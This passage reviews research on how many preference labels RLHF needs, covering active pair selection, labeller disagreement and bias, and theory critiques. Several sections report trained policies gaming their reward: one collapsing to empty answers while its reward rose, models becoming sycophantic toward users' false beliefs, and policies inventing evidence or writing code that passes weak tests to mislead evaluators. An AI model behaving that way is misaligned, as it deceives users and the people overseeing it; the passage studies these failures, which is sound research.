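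The best method, double Thompson sampling, picks a random member of an ensemble and takes the answer that this member scores highest among 100. It then repeats this with other random members until it finds a different answer to compare with the first. It needed about 3,000 labels to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000.

Coverage can explain part of this saving, but on-policy updates cannot. Two random answers will rarely include one like the best of 100, while double Thompson sampling selects such answers for labeling. Another method in the experiment also favored high-scoring answers but ignored uncertainty, and it needed far more labels, so the uncertainty estimates helped too.

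The baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained each reward model on only the latest 3,200 labels, so most of the 30,000 labels on randomly chosen queries affected the baseline's reward model only through earlier training. A reward model that kept training on all its labels might have reached the same level with fewer.

Choosing the pair with the most disagreement, the rule Asghari and colleagues later used, did very well at first in the 2024 experiment but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the rule uses labels to reduce uncertainty that does not matter, such as exactly how bad a poor answer is. In the 2026 experiment, the policy improved during training, so probably fewer of the 16 candidates were poor. This may be why the rule worked better there.

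### Savings in smaller studies

Das and colleagues tested their selection method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write positive film reviews. In a pool of 5,000 pairs, labeling 250 pairs chosen by the method gave a more accurate reward model than labeling 2,000 random pairs. A policy trained with labels on 500 chosen pairs beat one trained with labels on 2,000 random pairs in 60% of comparisons.

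This is a favorable case for active learning because a single quality, positive sentiment, decides every comparison, and a classifier supplies consistent labels. The practical version of the method uses only the features of the answers, so a developer could choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. In such a simple task, avoiding similar pairs may be enough.

Their second test used a 2-billion-parameter model and ordinary conversations. With 2,000 labels each, the policy from chosen pairs again won 60% of comparisons against the policy from randomly selected pairs. The researchers had deliberately put random selection at a disadvantage by including many close pairs, which made up 56% of the training set but only 43% of the collection it came from. The result shows that choosing pairs can help when many are uninformative, but it does not measure the saving on ordinary data.

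Ji and colleagues report that their method needs about half as many labels as standard DPO. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of 62,000 labelled pairs. Their method requests labels only for pairs where the model is unsure, and trains on the model's own predictions of the winner, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. The table shows scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last column is the average of the other five tests, calculated from the reported scores.

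| Training | Labels | Average of six | TruthfulQA | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| Chosen pairs only | 38,000 | 58.5 | 41.4 | 61.9 |
| Chosen pairs and pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 |
| Chosen pairs and pseudo-labels | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 60.1 |

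Choosing pairs did not save labels on its own. Without pseudo-labels, training on 38,000 labels for chosen pairs worked slightly worse than training on the first 35,700 labels of ordinary DPO. The full method's whole advantage comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on the other five tests it did slightly worse than DPO. With more pseudo-labels and only 16,000 human labels, the average on those five fell below that of the starting policy. These tests do not measure gold reward, so they cannot show whether the method keeps a reward model ahead of its optimizer.

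*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), a study with about 1,700 queries, also relied heavily on machine labels. A GPT model scored answers written by a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers trained an evaluator on those scores. The evaluator then labelled about 15,000 pairs for DPO.

With randomly chosen queries, this improved the policy by more than one percentage point on a chat benchmark and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training directly on the queried scores, without the evaluator, improved it by less than 0.1 points. Choosing queries as different as possible from those already chosen added another 0.34 to 0.6 points on MMLU. Most of the gain therefore came from the evaluator and the on-policy answers, and a smaller part came from choosing the queries.

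Some methods reduce the data used for training but not the number of labels collected. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that reward models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it in more than 67.5% of cases. The selected pairs came from existing preference datasets and were already labelled. The result shows that many labels were redundant, or even harmful, but a developer would save money only by identifying those pairs before labelling them.

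### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random and active selection in online DPO, where the labelled answers come from the current policy under both methods. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as labellers.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of policy and labeller on harmlessness. Active and random selection each had the higher win rate in six. With GPT-5-mini as the labeller, random selection had the higher win rate for all three policies, and the largest gap was 85% to 66%. Each setting was run only three times, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a tenfold saving.

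Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses. One policy trained on a safety reward model's labels gradually stopped answering. After 500 steps it gave an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate according to the reward model had risen above 70%. With this policy and labeller, random selection lowered scores on general ability tests by 9.6 points on average, though results varied widely between runs, while active selection left scores almost unchanged. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for stronger policies.

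Oh and colleagues attribute the null result to the strength of modern models, whose own answers vary enough that the models learn a lot even from random pairs. That may be part of the reason, but Asghari and colleagues also used a modern model with on-policy answers and still gained from choosing pairs.

The two studies also chose pairs by nearly opposite rules. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted lead. If a predicted lead of four points is right, the winner is almost certain and the label carries only about 0.13 bits of information. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which their ensemble disagreed, so the likely winner was often unclear.

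When the reward model scores one response far above the other, asking for a label can still be useful if the prediction is wrong, as it is when the model badly overrates an exploit. This might explain why active selection prevented some collapses without raising win rates elsewhere, although Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation. Labels from another reward model would not help if it made the same mistake.

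The two experiments also used labels differently. Oh and colleagues used them to update the policy directly, while Asghari and colleagues trained a separate reward model and used it to score many more answers, so a well-chosen label could affect training on thousands of unlabelled ones. The tenfold figure also compares the full method with offline RLHF, while Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random on-policy labels, a much stronger baseline.

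A poor selection rule can be worse than random choice. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun with 60 clear pairs and 40 close ones, always choosing the pair with the smallest predicted lead gave the worst results of the methods they tried. This rule used so many labels on the close pairs that it learned too little about the clear ones. Their own rules, which use both uncertainty and the predicted lead, did best. They also tested their greedy rule on real conversations, training a simple reward model on top of a frozen language model. The reward model predicted human choices more accurately when the greedy rule selected the pairs than when they were selected at random. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, the advantage was smaller and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

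Labels chosen for one model may also be less useful for a later one. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues from its experiments that different language models need different preference data, so it uses the model being trained to select the data. A developer who reuses labels for several generations of models may save fewer labels than an experiment with one model suggests.

The extra computation matters less when people do the labelling. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, active selection raised the time for each round of labelling and training from 9 to 181 seconds on one processor. The extra time is hard to justify when a machine provides the labels almost for free, but three minutes of computation costs little compared with having people judge a batch of answers. Before adopting a more elaborate method, a developer could compare it with random on-policy pairs using a few thousand labels.

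## Can more labels help when the labellers are wrong?

In most of the experiments so far, a machine stood in for the human labeller, and its labels were either all correct or wrong at random. Human labellers also make systematic errors, which lean in one direction. More labels reduce the effect of random errors, but they only reinforce systematic ones in the reward model.

Suppose each labeller has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers. The majority of 101 labels is then right 98% of the time. If the worse answer flatters the reader and the chance falls to 40%, the majority is wrong 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to a million such comparisons estimates the labellers' mistaken preference very precisely and scores the flattering answer 0.41 points higher.

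### How often do labellers agree?

Agreement varies with the task and with the guidance labellers receive. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set of long research reports, annotators agreed on 63% of pairs at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The developers dropped the pairs they still disagreed on. Annotators using written criteria for *LegalRewardBench* (2026) agreed about 80% of the time without seeing each other's labels. *TaP* (2025) also reports agreement close to 80%, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison.

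*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, gave annotators four options. All three annotators chose the same option on 39% of items, and exactly two did on another 53%. Two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random.

With two options, one can estimate an error rate from these figures. If two labellers err independently, each with probability e, then

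agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 63% corresponds to an error rate of about 25%, and 80% to 11%. Random errors at these rates multiply the number of labels needed by about 3.8 and 1.7, respectively, compared with perfect labels.

The estimate misses every error that labellers share. If they all prefer flattery, they agree perfectly and the formula gives an error rate of zero. Discussion can also raise agreement without raising accuracy, because one annotator may defer to another.

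Some disagreement between labellers isn't error. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. An ideal reward model would score such answers about equally, but real ones may not. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs with opposite preferences while developing Skywork-Reward-V2, their reward models tended to learn accidental features such as text format.

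People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM, a public set of chatbot ratings, where the same person gave different scores to identical answers to the same prompt. One person scored the same neutral reply about Kanye West 87 and 54, and another gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The paper classed only one of these inconsistencies as a change in genuine preference. Its explanations for the others include measurement problems and people having no settled opinion to report. Averaging many ratings from such people gives a stable number, but it is hard to say what that number measures.

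### A bias that survives unlimited labels

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if a developer has unlimited labels from people who favor agreement. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. A reward model can learn this only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. For each such pair, let p be the probability that labellers pick the agreeing answer, and compute

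average of log( p / (1 − p) )

If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on unlimited data gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when this number is positive.

The agreeing answer can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning, because a few falsehoods that labellers almost always reject can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Its average log-odds are then about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

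When the number is positive, optimization enlarges the bias. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's answers agree with the user's mistake and the rest correct it, and labellers pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal trained policy has 58 times the starting policy's odds of agreeing rather than correcting, so 94% of its answers agree with the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues tested for this tilt using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment did not examine the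 labels used to train the reward models, so some of the tilt could come from too few labels or a poor fit.

To correct this, they derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to bring agreement back to the starting policy's level. In the example above, the penalty is 0.41 points. It needs no more preference labels, but it needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the optimizer may exploit the detector's mistakes. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception. If so, a label from someone else would help more than another from the same person.

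### Answers that only look right

Labellers also make mistakes because they cannot check everything in the time they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that a policy gave before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a story of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. The researchers already knew which answers were correct.

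The question-answering policy was trained on two reward models, one fitted to general chat preferences and one to human judgements of this task. The programming policy was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitates the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
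|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The question-answering policies had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming policy wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

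These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer from the remaining text, and the reward models were not given the stories at all. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Those judges, however, had other aids that the reward models lacked.

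Chandna and colleagues then repeated the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

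The original experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead people, but it does illustrate what happens when the training signal contains almost no information about correctness. A reward model without access to the story can only score how convincing an argument sounds. Ten times as many labels on arguments alone would not change that, but giving the model the story did.

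### Does biased feedback require exponentially many labels?

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how systematic labelling error affects the number of samples needed. In the paper's setup, labels are biased with strength ε on a fraction α of prompts, and two possible gold rewards differ only on those prompts. According to the online abstract, telling the two rewards apart takes "exponentially many samples", given as exp(nαε²). This expression is odd because n is the paper's symbol for the number of queries.

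The theorem itself gives a different result. For any method that uses n queries, in the worse of the two cases,

expected loss ≥ (γ/4) × exp(−n α κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the gold reward at stake on the biased prompts. The exponential has a minus sign, so it describes how quickly the bound on the loss shrinks as queries accumulate. Solving for the number of queries needed to bring the loss down to η gives

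n ≥ log( γ/(4η) ) / (α κ)

For small ε, κ is about 8ε², so this requirement is of order log(γ/η)/(αε²), which grows only logarithmically with the precision. With 1% of prompts biased, ε = 0.1 and a target loss of γ/100, the bound is about 4,000 queries. Making the target 100 times smaller raises the bound to only about 9,600.

Gaikwad then adds a "calibration oracle", which marks the biased prompts. In the same example, about 230 labels on marked prompts are enough, but finding that many marked prompts takes about 23,000 draws. The proof of the lower bound also counts draws, including prompts that the learner skips, so its figure of 4,000 is comparable to the 23,000 draws, not the 230 labels. Both draw counts depend on α and ε in the same way. The theorem without the oracle has no exponential barrier, so the oracle cannot have removed one.

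There is a more basic problem in how the paper describes the labels. It has labellers favor the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. But the better answer also changes from one world to the other. For ε = 0.1 and two answers A and B, the setup and the proof differ as follows:

| | Labellers pick A when A is better | Labellers pick A when B is better |
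|---|---|---|
| The setup as worded | 60% | 60% |
| What the proof assumes | 60% | 40% |

In the first row, the labels look the same whichever answer is better, so the two worlds can't be distinguished with any number of labels. If the two rewards mirror each other on these prompts, every method loses at least half of γ in one of the worlds. Marking the biased prompts doesn't help, because their labels are still uninformative. In the second row, labellers are right 60% of the time in both worlds. Their errors are random, so a majority vote removes them.

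Correcting random error takes a moderate number of labels, not exponentially many, and no number of labels can correct a perfectly disguised bias.

Gaikwad's practical suggestion still holds. If the errors are random, a developer who knows which prompts have unreliable labels can collect 230 labels on those prompts instead of labelling all 23,000 prompts. If the errors are systematic, the developer can send those prompts to experts, and about 15 labels from experts who are right 90% of the time would settle the question. Both counts assume that those prompts share a single error, so that a label on any of them helps with all of them. Unrelated errors would each need their own labels, just as unrelated exploits do.

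A real detector would be imperfect. Suppose it finds 90% of the biased prompts but also marks 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the prompts it marks would then be biased, so reaching 230 biased prompts would take around 1,500 labels, still far fewer than 23,000. Gaikwad suggests building detectors from the disagreement between two reward models, or from a reward model's errors on a carefully checked sample. The paper outlines experiments on this but reports no results.

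### When cheap labels can replace expert ones

If experts only need to judge some of the answers, non-experts or AI systems could label the rest. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give four conditions under which cheap labels reduce the number of expert labels. Their example is a student doctor who prescribes painkillers for a recurring morning headache, where an experienced doctor would order a blood test. In terms of that example, the conditions are:

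1. The student gives two patients the same advice exactly when the expert does, although the advice itself may be wrong.
2. Any advice the expert gives is advice the student would give to some patient.
3. A small number D of quantities is enough to describe all the advice.
4. If the student treats two patients almost alike, the expert does not treat them very differently.

The policy first learns from thousands of cheap labels which patients to group together and what medical advice looks like. It then uses a few expert labels to learn a correction, called an adapter, that matches each group with the right advice.

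In the resulting bound, the number of expert labels grows with the desired accuracy ε roughly as (1/ε)^(D+2). Without the cheap labels, the exponent becomes D′+2, where D′ is the much larger number of quantities in a general-purpose representation of the prompts. With D = 2, D′ = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this gives 10,000 expert labels with the cheap labels and a trillion without them. But the constants matter a great deal. Even with D = 2 and every unspecified factor set to one, the full formula gives about 2.7 billion expert labels. Both formulas give a sufficient number of labels, so they do not prove that learning from experts alone requires more. They also assume that the first stage has succeeded perfectly.

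The conditions are a useful test of a source of cheap labels. A student who prescribed painkillers for every headache would fail the first condition, because the expert distinguishes morning headaches from others. Expert labels would have to teach that distinction from scratch. The researchers expect crowd workers without medical training to fail it for the same reason, and they do not expect the fourth condition to hold for crowdsourced preferences either.

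AI labellers are at least consistent. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and a Claude model scored the sections of 50 research papers twice, and the model's two sets of scores matched more closely than the people's. The paper warns that a model may also repeat the same bias in every round. AI labels therefore need less repetition, but a second AI label on the same pair is a poor check on the first.

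*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a bias of this kind in an AI judge and in Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had learned mostly from machine labels. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories about them and one without. The judge and the models picked the personalized answer much more often than the participants did. The judge predicted 59.6% of the participants' choices correctly and the models averaged 58.8%, both close to the score from always guessing the more common choice.

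A small model fitted to fewer than 300 human comparisons predicted 72.8% of the choices. It compares the two answers on 12 features, such as whether an answer makes unwarranted personal assumptions. A language model proposed the features and scored many of them, but only the human choices determined their weights. The test covered only pairs on which participants had a clear preference, but it suggests that it is sensible to have machines score the features and use a few hundred human comparisons to weight them.

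### How much can one label carry?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that human judgement sets a limit which more labels cannot overcome. What a person wants first becomes a judgement in the person's mind and then a label, and information can get lost at both steps. Let C be the largest amount of information, in nats, that can pass through both. If there are M equally likely wishes, and each calls for a different action, then

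error rate ≥ 1 − (C + log 2) / log M

The formula does not include the number of labels, so with 1,000 possible wishes and labels that carry one bit each, the error rate is at least 80% however large the dataset is.

Cao's conclusion that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound" does not carry over to a reward model that learns one shared set of preferences. In Cao's setup, every decision involves a new hidden wish, and the learner gets only one piece of feedback about it. In ordinary RLHF, many labels concern the same gold reward, so their information adds up. With nine one-bit labels about the same wish, the inequality no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

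It fits personal preferences better. If every user wants something different, a chatbot that gets one comparison from each new user cannot learn much about any of them. In the example, an error rate of 10% requires about eight bits of information per wish. One comparison cannot provide that much, but a sentence of explanation might.

The argument also applies to mistakes that labellers never notice. If no labeller can spot a certain kind of bug, the labels carry no information about it, however many there are. The developer then has to improve the labellers' judgement, for example by giving them more time, a tool that runs the program, or the full story.

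### Are the most informative pairs the hardest to judge?

Active learning often selects pairs whose winner is hard to predict, and people may find the same pairs hard to judge. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest this. Participants preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The gap could be due to chance in samples this small, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing. Liu and colleagues also report that even trained annotators struggled with ambiguous pairs.

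If the changes of mind were random slips, these rates would mean that a single label is right about 71% of the time on a slight preference and 85% of the time on a strong one. A label on a slight preference would then carry about 0.13 bits of information and one on a strong preference about 0.38, so it would take about three labels on slight preferences to learn as much as from one on a strong preference. A label on a strong preference is still wasted if the reward model already confidently predicts the winner.

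Systematic errors do more damage on close pairs. Suppose labellers give longer answers an undeserved bonus of 0.41 points. If the shorter answer is really two points better, it still wins 83% of comparisons instead of 88%. If it is only 0.2 points better, it wins 45% instead of 55%, so the majority favors the wrong answer. A selection rule that concentrates on close pairs therefore collects more labels where a small bias can reverse the majority.

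There is no direct evidence on this. Asghari and colleagues and Dwaracherla and colleagues used simulated labellers that made more random errors on close pairs, so the tenfold savings already allow for those errors. But the simulated errors never systematically favoured longer or more flattering answers. A developer could compare error rates by having experts relabel a few hundred pairs that the algorithm selected and a few hundred random ones. If ordinary labellers disagree with the experts much more often on the selected pairs, some of the saving is not real, and experts should label those pairs instead.
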